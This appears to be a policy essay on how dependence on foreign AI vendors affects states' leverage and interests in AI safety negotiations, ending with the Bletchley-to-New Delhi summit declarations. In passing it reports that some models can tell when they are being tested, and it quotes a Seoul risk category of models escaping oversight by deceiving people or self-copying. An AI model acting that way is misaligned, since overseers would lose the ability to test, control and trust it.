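# How dependence on foreign AI vendors shapes states' positions in safety negotiations

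## What states import and what they negotiate about

Most governments rely on foreign AI technology. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models (frontier models) are nearly all American or Chinese, and American companies own most of the computing power that runs them. A ministry in Jakarta or Warsaw that wants software to summarise its case files will normally rent a model from an American firm, or download one that an American or Chinese firm has published. Since 2023, governments have also been negotiating over how to limit the harm AI might do, from automated cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. In those talks, states that buy the technology negotiate with the states whose companies sell it, and it is far from obvious how this dependence affects the buyers' positions.

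An AI-importing state gets most of its advanced models, chips or cloud services from foreign companies. A producer state hosts the developers of the most capable models, which in practice means the United States and China. A vendor is a company that supplies models or the computing they run on. Policy writers use "middle powers" for advanced or influential states that host no frontier developer. A safety regime is the set of rules, declarations, institutions and testing standards that governments build together to limit harm from AI.

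### The layers of supply

An AI service depends on several layers of other products, and different companies control each layer. Chips are the bottom layer. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), a single company holds 80% or more of the world market at several successive steps in the chip supply chain. ASML, a Dutch firm, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of those used for AI. Each step is a chokepoint, meaning that so few actors control it that they can deny it to everyone else. Buyers have few alternatives. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI computing, estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* pages that China's Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing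 power as Nvidia in 2026.

Chips go into data centres, whose owners either use them or rent them out over the internet as cloud services. Each country's share of computing power depends on whether one counts by the location of the data centres or by their owners. The UN panel, counting by location, reports that the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China 15% and the rest of the world 10%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, found the same shares for the United States and China. Epoch AI, which has since retired the paper's dataset, estimated that it covered only 10–20% of the world's cluster capacity but judged the spread between countries broadly representative. The percentages give the order of magnitude but are probably not much more precise than that.

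Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad (*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). For an importing state, who owns the computing power matters more than where it is located, because American cloud companies often build overseas. If one of them owns a data centre in Frankfurt, the site is on German territory but an American company controls it.

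American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the United Nations panel, and private firms made 91% of the total. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites South Korean science ministry figures that credit South Korea with eight models, which would leave five for all other countries. Cost explains much of this concentration. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of how AI export controls affect other countries' security, puts the standard cluster for frontier work at 100,000 chips and its price at three to five billion dollars. It also notes that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so a determined state can always build a model at last year's level.

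Applications are the top layer: the tutoring app, the bank's fraud detector, the assistant that drafts a doctor's notes. Control is far more dispersed here, since a local firm can build a useful application without owning anything beneath it. It also inherits every weakness of what lies beneath, because an application stops when its model does. Washington, for its part, would like to sell all the layers together. In April 2026 the US Department of Commerce began taking applications for a programme that gives federal support to groups of American firms offering foreign buyers the whole stack as a package, which CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) describes as a bid to shape global standards as well as markets. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.)

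### Three ways of using a foreign model

The most common arrangement is access to a model over the internet. The model stays on the vendor's computers or a cloud company's, and the user sends requests and gets answers back. The vendor can end this access within hours whenever it likes, and its government can order it to. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models. The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers late that day. Customers who had bought the models through a big cloud platform also lost access. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that the legal duty fell on Anthropic, so the platforms could not supply the models in its place.

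A state can instead have a foreign model, or the foreign cloud that carries it, hosted in a data centre at home. Vendors market this heavily as "sovereign AI", but the arrangements differ greatly in who can end the service. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, sort the cloud versions by who runs them. In the weakest, an American company owns and operates the local site and adds software controls, such as letting the customer keep the encryption keys. Keeping the keys from the company stops it from reading the data but not from ending the service. Microsoft and Amazon have promised European customers that they would fight a suspension order in court, which suggests that such an order could reach them. An American company running the local site could cut off service nearly as quickly as if it supplied the service over the internet.

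A local firm may run the site on the American company's technology. In France, S3NS, which the defence group Thales controls, does this with Google's cloud, and a venture called Bleu does it with Microsoft's. Foreign engineers don't operate the site, but the operator still needs updates and licences from abroad, so a cut-off would probably take effect over weeks or months rather than overnight. This is an estimate, since the timing depends on contracts that outsiders rarely see. The strongest version, which defence and intelligence agencies favour, is an installation disconnected from the vendor's network. It should keep working through a dispute until its software and chips become outdated. However, Meinhardt and colleagues note doubts about how complete the disconnection is, particularly in European defence ministries that rely heavily on American cloud companies.

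Even when a state hosts a foreign model at home, the vendor still chooses the model. OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments, adapts its models to local languages and helps pay for local data centres that can run them, but a partner state cannot inspect or alter the underlying model. The state also cannot hold OpenAI to its plans. The company decided on its own to shelve its British data-centre project.

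In the third arrangement, a state runs its own copy of an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run such a model. Nobody can switch off a downloaded copy, but others can withhold or block later models. China could tell its companies to stop publishing, and in July 2026 the United States was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese open-weight models. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and the machines to run them. They estimate that this would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for sensitive public services.

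States that fall back on open-weight models get less capable systems. In October 2026, these models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. They are also harder to keep safe, because users can strip out a downloaded model's safeguards and its developer can neither monitor nor recall it. Importing states fear that a foreign government could cut off their access to a closed model, but cutting off access is also the only way to withdraw a dangerous model once people are using it. An importing state's desire for secure access therefore conflicts with its desire for a working safety regime.

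Few governments have escaped dependence on foreign vendors by building their own AI. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index with data to June 2026, tracks 184 government-backed projects to build national computing, models or datasets. More than three-fifths of them disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. These figures suggest that a national data centre mostly shifts a country's dependence from American clouds to American chips. This still matters, because a supplier would find it much harder to take back an installed chip than to cut off a subscription.

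### What the negotiations are about

Declarations and treaties on safety get the most public attention. Ministers or heads of government endorse declarations, which bind nobody. The best-known came out of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and reached New Delhi in 2026. Treaties bind the states that ratify them, and the main example is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States argue over which dangers a text names, what developers must do before they release a model, whether anybody checks, and who takes part in the talks. All 193 members of the United Nations were invited to Geneva in July 2026 for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings (2026) lists among half a dozen gatherings in about six weeks. Yet 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the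 major discussions of AI governance, according to a UN trade agency count cited by the UN panel.

Compute controls are legal limits on who may buy, use or remotely access advanced AI chips. Most are export controls, which require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign persons. The United States began in October 2022 with controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide rule that gave eighteen close allies preferential access, gave states under arms embargo almost none, and capped the computing power everyone else could import. The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it, which left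 importing states to negotiate for themselves. These negotiations rarely mention safety, but they affect it because whoever decides where the chips go largely decides who can train or run a dangerous model.

Evaluation standards, the most technical subject, cover which tests a model must pass, who runs them, who sees the results, and whether one country accepts another's verdict. The United Nations panel found that developers design most of the methods themselves and that government experts mainly receive the data developers choose to share, whereas aircraft and medicines go through independent testing. The panel adds that some models can tell when they are being tested. Outside testers therefore want to examine models' internal workings, which for a closed model requires the developer's consent. Importing states also have a stake in what the tests cover, because models produce unsafe answers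 more readily in languages with little training text than in English, and a test written in California may well miss a mobile-money fraud conducted in Swahili.

### Degrees of dependence

The line between AI-importing states and the rest is blurry. France's Mistral trains its own models and publishes many as open weights, which other governments build on. In its August update, CNAS (2026) found Mistral tied with Google as the second most common base for national models, behind Meta. France is therefore a modest exporter of models. But Brookings notes that Mistral increasingly relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft for money and customers. France's "sovereign" clouds, S3NS and Bleu, also run on American technology. Canada is in a similar position, though it has less influence abroad. Cohere, a Toronto company, trains language models for businesses, and the federal government agreed in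 late 2024 to put up to C$240 million towards its computing. The American company CoreWeave was to operate the data centre, in Canada. Both countries count as AI-importing states because of their chips and much of their cloud, but they would lose less than most if an American vendor cut them off.

Producer states also depend on imports. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, Taiwanese manufacturing and South Korean memory chips, so the Netherlands can be heavily dependent at one layer of the supply chain and nearly indispensable at another. How much this dependence matters changes with the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) uses the term "frontier premium" for the gap between the best systems and the open or otherwise cheap alternatives. Losing an American supplier would inconvenience a state when the gap is small, but would leave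 it without capabilities its rivals have when the gap is wide.

A state's fallback is whatever it is left with if there is no agreement, which may be another supplier, a domestic model, or very little. The fallback affects both the state's interest in a safety regime and its leverage in negotiating one. Interest is how much the state would gain from a regime, whether or not it can bring one about. Leverage is its ability to change what others agree to by offering or withholding something they need. A state can have a strong interest in a regime but no leverage.

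Governments also act for reasons that have little to do with their suppliers, such as alliances, elections, hopes of investment or a minister's convictions. Whether a dependent state signs a text therefore proves little about the effect of dependence unless those reasons are considered too. The questions in each case are whether dependence changed what the state wanted and whether it changed what the state could get.

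## Why dependence might weaken or strengthen a state's hand

Scholars studied trade dependence for decades before states began importing AI, and they disagree about its effects. Some think that a state relying on a foreign supplier must eventually give way to the supplier's government. Others argue that suppliers need customers, so a large enough buyer can set conditions. Both groups write mostly about leverage, while a smaller literature, largely on pollution treaties, deals with states' interests.

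### What a supplier can threaten

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of how trade dependence creates political power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Both sides gain from trade, so either can hurt the other by stopping it, and the side that would suffer less can use that threat to win concessions on unrelated matters. Hirschman's main example was Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, but Bulgaria made up only one or two per cent of Germany's, so a break in trade would have hurt Bulgaria far more. Hirschman added that such trade also changes what the weaker state wants, because the firms that depend on it lobby for friendly relations. Software firms that have built their products on one American model would have the same reason to lobby their government against offending Washington.

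In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two kinds of exposure. Sensitivity is the harm a disruption does before a state has had time to adjust. Vulnerability is the harm that remains once the state has adjusted as well as it can, and this gives a supplier's government lasting power. If a vendor withdraws the model behind a tax office's helpline, the office is sensitive if calls go unanswered for a week, but vulnerable only if no other model can do the job by the end of the year.

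In *Import Imperatives*, the analyst Anton Leicht ranks the threats an AI-importing state faces. A vendor may raise prices, which matters little to a buyer who can switch to a competitor. Suppliers may ration computing power, which is harder to guard against because AI, unlike oil, cannot be stockpiled. In the worst case, the state loses access completely. Leicht recommends preparing for this with secure domestic computing for national-security work and a second-best developer within reach, such as Mistral for the European allies.

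Dependence does not always produce concessions. Keohane and Nye studied the disputes between the United States and Canada that had reached presidents and prime ministers. In the decades after the Second World War, Canada got its way about as often as the United States did, although it depended far more on the trade. Its officials cared more about each dispute and coordinated better. Hirschman similarly argued in a 1978 article that a large state spreads its attention over the whole world, while a small one thinks hard about its large partner. Small states that import AI may therefore do better than their dependence would lead us to expect, at least on matters that no senior official in Washington is following.

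Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), looked at networks rather than pairs of states. Payments and data run through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their main cases is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging system banks use for most international transfers. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the September 11 attacks, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

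American cloud companies are hubs in the same sense. With the right legal powers, Washington could use them to see what each foreign customer runs and to cut customers off. A safety regime would also need to find out who is training a dangerous model, so an importing state that wants the rules enforced would probably have to accept some surveillance of its own computing.

### What a customer can threaten

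Daniel Drezner argued in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that the governments with the largest home markets decide which rules the world follows. Everyone else adopts their standards when they agree, but rival standards persist when they disagree, whatever smaller states or international organisations prefer.

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the law professor Anu Bradford explained how one large market can spread its rules on its own, using the European Union as her main example. The market's regulators must be competent and willing to write strict rules. The rules must cover something that cannot move away, such as consumers. Firms must find it cheaper to make one version of a product for the whole world. AI meets this last condition only in part. A rule about how developers train a model will probably spread, because nobody wants to train a frontier model twice. A rule about what the model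 may do for its users can stay local, since a vendor can switch off a feature or delay a launch in one region.

Buying AI from a foreign vendor makes a state dependent on that vendor, but it also makes the state a customer the vendor wants to keep. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how scarce computing power is. If computing power is scarce, a vendor that loses Portugal as a customer can quickly sell the same capacity to someone else, so Portugal's business gives it very little leverage.

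### An invented bargain

To illustrate the effect of a fallback with invented numbers, suppose a producer state and an importing state are negotiating over testing and access, and a deal would be worth 100 to the two of them together. Assume they split equally whatever the deal adds to their combined fallbacks, as in the solution the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for evenly matched bargainers. The producer's fallback is 20. If the importer's is 10, the deal adds 70, and each side gets 35 more than its fallback, which gives the importer 45.

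| The importing state | Its fallback | What the deal adds | Importer ends up with | Producer ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a good alternative model | 30 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Has a mediocre alternative | 10 | 70 | 45 | 55 |
| Is locked in to one vendor | −20 | 100 | 30 | 70 |

A state with a negative fallback would be worse off without a deal than if it had never bought any AI, perhaps because it has dismissed the staff who used to do the work. The locked-in state gains 50 from the deal, going from −20 to 30, while the state with a good alternative gains 25. The locked-in state therefore has the greatest interest in an agreement and the least leverage over its terms.

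An importer can improve its share by raising its own fallback, and each extra point brings it half a point in the deal. It can also lower the producer's. Suppose the state with the mediocre alternative makes a component that the producer's chip factories need. If it threatens to withhold the component and this cuts the producer's fallback from 20 to 0, its own share rises from 45 to 55. (The producer has to believe the threat, and carrying it out would probably damage the importer's fallback as well.)

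Importing states do better in this example than many would in practice, because the example assumes no deal is possible without them. The United States and China could write rules for their own developers without asking Indonesia, and Indonesia would get the safer models anyway. Its signature would add almost nothing to the deal's total value, so it would have almost no leverage over the rules, however good its fallback was.

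### Who wants strict rules

In 1994 Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta proposed that whether a state wants a strict environmental treaty depends on how badly the pollution harms it and how much it would have to pay to cut its own. Rating states high or low on each factor gives four types. *National Self-interest* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta 2002) restated the theory and reviewed how well it had performed.

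| | Low harm from the problem | High harm from the problem |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost of regulating** | Bystander | Pusher |
| **High cost of regulating** | Dragger | Intermediate |

On this grid, an AI-importing state looks like a pusher. Fraud and cyberattacks reach it wherever the model was trained, and it has no frontier industry to restrain. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that by default such countries get all the risks of AI and the fewest of its benefits. If AI displaces workers in the United States, the government can tax the companies that profit. The Portuguese or Kenyan government would find those companies much harder to tax. Producer states also suffer harm, but strict rules would cost them more than they would cost importers. Producers are therefore intermediates or draggers, depending on how seriously they take the danger.

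Dependence may move an importing state out of the pusher category. If its government believes that supporting strict rules could lead to a loss of access to models or chips, it has more to lose from regulating, and the state becomes an intermediate. The government may also fail to see the harm, and the state will then behave like a bystander. Perceptions can change quickly. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta point out that West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how much damage their own forests had suffered.

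The grid has a mixed record. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's own tests, it largely held for the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. For acid rain in Europe, it explained the pushers well, but most other countries did little. Rowlands (1995) used it to predict whether each of 24 countries would be a pusher, dragger or passive intermediate on climate change. It was right about 11 of them, modestly better than the eight or so expected from random guessing. Interviews by Kawashima (1997) in five industrialised countries suggest that the grid falls short partly because leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan pushed for emission cuts regardless of the evidence on harm or cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta offer the grid only as a first estimate of where a country will stand.

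They also found that states hoping to sell pollution-control technology favoured stricter rules. A state with a promising business in testing AI systems might want strict testing requirements for the same reason.

### A test from nuclear weapons

Evidence on whether dependence makes states give up something they want is hard to collect, because a state that gives in early leaves little trace. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found a way to study this for nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, the US Congress passed laws that made it credible that Washington would cut off economic and military support to states seeking the bomb. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) tested the effect of this threat with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions episodes, and case histories of South Korea and Taiwan.

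The sanctions Washington imposed did not stop programmes already under way, but the threat of sanctions deterred states from starting one. Miller explains this as a selection effect. Leaders whose countries depended on the United States for trade or protection saw what they stood to lose and never began, so the states Washington ended up punishing were those with little to lose.

According to a profile of Brown University's Nicholas Miller, nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since. The two that persevered after 1980, Iran and Iraq, did not depend much on the United States. In his doctoral thesis, Miller (2014) attributed most of the decline to the threat of sanctions. The thesis also presents Taiwan as a case in which pressure can stop even an existing programme if the government is dependent and had underestimated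 the risk of sanctions.

Miller later turned the work into a book, which Saunders, Coe and colleagues reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (2019). The reviewers broadly accepted that the sanctions worked but doubted parts of Miller's account. Andrew Coe objected that Miller had neglected the Soviet Union, which in Coe's view colluded with the United States to keep the bomb from both sides' allies. Julia Macdonald noted that the effect of sanctions is hard to isolate because supplier states set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted sales of nuclear materials, in the same years. So few programmes began after 1980 that statistics alone probably cannot settle the matter.

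Miller's selection effect makes the record of AI negotiations hard to interpret. If no importing state openly defies Washington, dependence may have no effect, or its effect may be so strong that no state tries. A government that drops a proposal because it expects retaliation leaves no act of defiance to count. Dependence served non-proliferation only because Washington wanted non-proliferation. A supplier's government that disliked international AI rules could use the same threat to keep its customers from speaking up for them.

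### The dispute over middle powers

Leicht thinks most states are now in roughly this position. Campaigners for AI safety have hoped to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers, using domestic laws, calls at the United Nations for "red lines", and proposed treaties. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that this doesn't work, because an American developer can enlist its own government against a foreign rule that becomes a real burden. Leicht adds that such rules spread best when mid-level officials settle them quietly, and that heads of government now watch AI too closely for that. If this is right, it removes the advantage that helped Canada in its disputes with the United States.

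Leicht also thinks the attempt does harm. It lets American opponents of AI regulation present such rules as a foreign import. It also reduces campaigners' influence at home, because they are asking a government to use scarce leverage on a global cause instead of its own needs. Leicht would rather campaigners helped governments defend against misuse and keep their economies afloat. Leicht and Ball (2026) are more optimistic in *The Race Worth Winning*, arguing that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

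Leicht concedes that states with a strong position in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but says that using it would be "economically suicidal". People disagree about how far states could push this leverage. Leicht describes a proposal by two campaigning organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to jointly threaten to sabotage critical digital infrastructure unless development stops. Leicht calls this an honest account of what success would take, and therefore a sign that it will not happen, because every member would have strong reasons to defect.

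Forethought, a research group, has suggested a milder trade, in which allies keep supplying frontier chips and the United States keeps supplying frontier models. The United States might stop needing the chips once its AI is powerful enough, so Forethought proposes that the allies demand kill switches on American data centres, which they could use to retaliate if Washington broke the deal. It seems very unlikely that any American president would agree to this.

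Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four less dramatic strategies for gaining leverage, which fit the bargaining example quite well. A state that specialises in part of the supply chain weakens the producer's fallback, because the producer would have to do without that state's contribution. A state that hedges, by mixing suppliers and insisting that their products are interchangeable, improves its own fallback. States that share computing and bargain together offer a bigger market, and Brookings likewise argues that middle powers can preserve some freedom of choice only collectively. A state that aligns itself with one superpower gets quick and privileged access but, Chatham House warns, may have to accept that superpower's standards even where they conflict with its own preferences. Those would include standards on safety.

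Other critics think Leicht gives up too much. Leicht has estimated that a frontier laboratory outside the United States would cost $500 billion, shared by a coalition that would have to hold together under American pressure. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, replied that arguing at that scale risks becoming a case for doing nothing. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, makes a different objection, warning that Europe would only deepen its dependence if it tied its industry to American laboratories.

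Most of these replies are about access to AI, while Leicht's argument is about safety. Forethought wants allies to bargain for frontier models, and a state could get them without making any model safer. Leicht and the critics largely agree that chokepoints give states leverage, but they have said much less about why a government would use that leverage to seek safety rules, which is the point Leicht's case mostly depends on.

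Leverage also depends on the technology. Winter-Levy and two co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, divide the possible futures by the speed of AI progress and by the frontier premium. In Chokepoint World, which combines fast progress with a large premium, one company or a small group has systems that nobody else can copy, and Washington has the motive and the means to restrict them. Allies may lobby for privileged access for their government agencies, but the public gets little. The other three combinations are Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. The Carnegie analysts recommend looking for supply-chain leverage in almost all of these futures and think it is most valuable where AI most threatens middle powers. They also caution that speed and premium are linked, since progress that depends on huge amounts of computing could be fast and also create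 a large premium.

In the invented bargain, the importer's fallback depends on the frontier premium. When open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, most states are close to the top row of the table. As the gap widens, they move towards the bottom, even if they do nothing. Open-weight models lag by six or seven months in cyber capabilities, which would hardly matter to a tax office but might be intolerable for a cyber-defence agency facing attackers with the newest models. The same state can therefore have a decent fallback in one ministry and a terrible one in another.

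### Predictions to test

The theories disagree at several points where the record of the past few years can help decide between them.

1. Importing states ask for stricter safety rules than producer states do. The Sprinz and Vaahtoranta grid implies this for any importer that does not fear for its access. Importers that face no such threat and still oppose strict rules, or ignore them, would count against it.
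2. The more a state depends on one supplier, the closer its position moves to that of the supplier's government, and the effect grows with the frontier premium. This should work in both directions, so that dependent states back safety rules when Washington does and drop them when it does not. Heavily dependent states that sign what their supplier refuses to sign would contradict it.
3. Producer states make concessions to importers that have a decent fallback or control something the producer needs. Importers that have only a strong interest get nothing. After a cut-off, then, a government should gain more by finding another supplier than by asking for better rules.
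4. A large importer can attach safety conditions to sales in its own market for as long as vendors would rather comply than leave. If it retreats under pressure from a producer state while the vendors still want its customers, Leicht's view has done better than Drezner's or Bradford's.
5. States with leverage spend it on chips, access or investment rather than on safety. One clear case of a government giving up some of these to get a safety rule would be strong evidence the other way.

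## The AI summit declarations, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Four AI summits between November 2023 and February 2026 ended with declarations, which together are the widest record of what AI-importing states are willing to sign. Britain hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park, followed by South Korea, France and India. All four hosts import most of their advanced AI. Their dependence changed far less between summits than the declarations did, so dependence alone cannot explain why the declarations changed.

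### What the governments signed

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. The United States and China both signed. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and models that people cannot keep under control. According to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, published by the UK government in 2023, developers of unusually powerful models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for making them safe, including by testing them.

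The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific promises. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a short declaration, with an annex on cooperation in safety science. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers agreed that a model would pose a severe risk if it could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could escape human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to define the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris.

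The ministers also accepted a growing role in promoting "credible external evaluations" of dangerous models developed in their own countries. In practice, AI importers such as India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria endorsed scrutiny that would fall mainly on American firms. The Biden administration also signed, but China, which had signed at Bletchley, did not.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds. Its signatories praised the earlier summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but the only danger they promised to keep addressing was AI's effect on the integrity of information. Their first priority was to make AI more accessible. They also wanted to avoid market concentration, study AI's effects on jobs and energy, and start the UN's dialogue on AI governance (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

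The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", and it uses "voluntary" ten times. In its passage on "Secure and Trusted AI", the signatories recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). They also welcomed a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks, which is optional and open to any country. The declaration does not state any responsibility of developers for their models. Much of the rest concerns spreading AI more widely.

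| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Risks** | Catastrophic harm, misuse, loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons, evasion of human oversight | Information integrity | None specified beyond "potential security aspects" |
| **Developers** | Strong responsibility for safety | Particular responsibility, with thresholds to follow | A note of earlier voluntary commitments | Voluntary measures led by industry |
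| **Testing** | Safety tests by developers, better public expertise | External evaluations, shared test data and guidelines | No specific plan for frontier models | Voluntary collection of tools |
| **Access to AI** | Help for developing countries to build capacity | Fair sharing of benefits, resources for small firms | First priority, with a platform for public-interest AI | Main theme, with a voluntary charter on spreading AI |
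| **Sovereignty** | Freedom to regulate according to national circumstances | Each government responsible for its own jurisdiction | National ownership of AI strategies | Respect for "national sovereignty" and national laws |
| **Signatories** | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency |
| **Producer states** | United States and China | United States | China | United States and China |

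Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Türkiye also signed in New Delhi. In a little over two years, these 26 governments went from endorsing a text about catastrophic harm to endorsing one that does not contain the word "risk". Either their positions had changed or their signatures were never strong evidence of their positions.

### The refusals in Paris

The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, for different stated reasons. Washington disliked its emphasis on multilateral cooperation and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Indian news site The Wire reported the same objection to multilateralism, citing an unnamed official quoted in the *Financial Times*.

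The US vice president, JD Vance, came to the summit to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, as Nover (2025) reported in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*. In his speech, Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and criticised the EU's rules on online content and personal data. He also warned importing states about their choice of supplier. He compared partnership with authoritarian states to earlier purchases of cheap surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, and said it would leave a country chained to a foreign master. He said the most powerful systems would be built in the United States with American chips.

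Britain gave almost the opposite explanation to Washington's. The government agreed with much of the statement but wanted more clarity about global governance and more on national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the text. The trade body UKAI cautiously welcomed the refusal, partly because it would help British firms work closely with American partners.

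Britain's later conduct makes its explanation for refusing to sign in Paris harder to believe. A year after that summit, it signed the New Delhi text, which omits the UN dialogue and has even less on national security than the Paris text. If those gaps had been the whole reason, Britain should have refused again. The obvious difference is that the United States signed in New Delhi. Still, the security concern may have been real, since the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit. Ministers may also have decided that a second public refusal was not worth the trouble.

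Most importing states did not follow Washington. Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and the United Arab Emirates all signed in Paris, although they all rely on American chips and cloud companies. This is weak evidence against the prediction that a dependent state's position will move towards its supplier's, because the statement did not burden American companies and Washington had little reason to punish anyone for signing it.

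The EU members' signatures are also less independent than they look. All 27 members and the EU itself are on the Paris list. The member governments had unanimously approved endorsement by written vote four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the EU's *End of written procedure* (2025). Nearly half of the 60 entries on the Canadian government's list therefore came from governments that had already coordinated their position in Brussels.

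There is little sign that France weakened the text in the last days to win over the Americans. A draft dated three days before the summit, which the Council of the EU circulated as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is almost the same as the final version. The most noticeable change replaced a sentence about mapping existing AI governance with one taking note of discussions in other forums. The language on multilateralism and diversity stayed in. The draft already lacked Seoul's language on weapons and loss of control, so if France had dropped that language to please Washington, it gained nothing by doing so.

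### A longer list in New Delhi

India finished writing its declaration before the delegates arrived. On 10 February 2026, six days before the summit opened, the Council of the EU circulated a revised draft headed *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) that differs from the final text only in small corrections and a blank for the number of countries. The word "revised" implies at least one earlier version. Any bargaining over the wording therefore happened before the summit, out of public view, and the delegates in New Delhi were mainly deciding whether to sign.

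The Indian government then published the declaration a day late, on 21 February, so that more countries could join. The technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that there was "huge consensus" and that the government was only trying to "maximise the number", according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). Vaishnaw compared the total with the 60 or so signatories in Paris, the Deccan Herald reported, and stressed that all the major countries had signed.

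Published totals differ because the list kept growing and because some reports counted only countries. India's first figure of 88 comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then raised the total to 91, according to the Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026), although the headline counted all 91 as nations. The Indian foreign ministry's list has 92 entries because Colombia also joined. Two of the 92 are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

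The Paris totals vary for similar reasons. The Canadian government's list has 60 entries, CSIS counted 61, and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64. On the day of the refusals, the French presidency said more countries might still sign, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025).

The United States signed the declaration a day after Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. In the speech, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he aimed his case against safety policy directly at importing states, arguing that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

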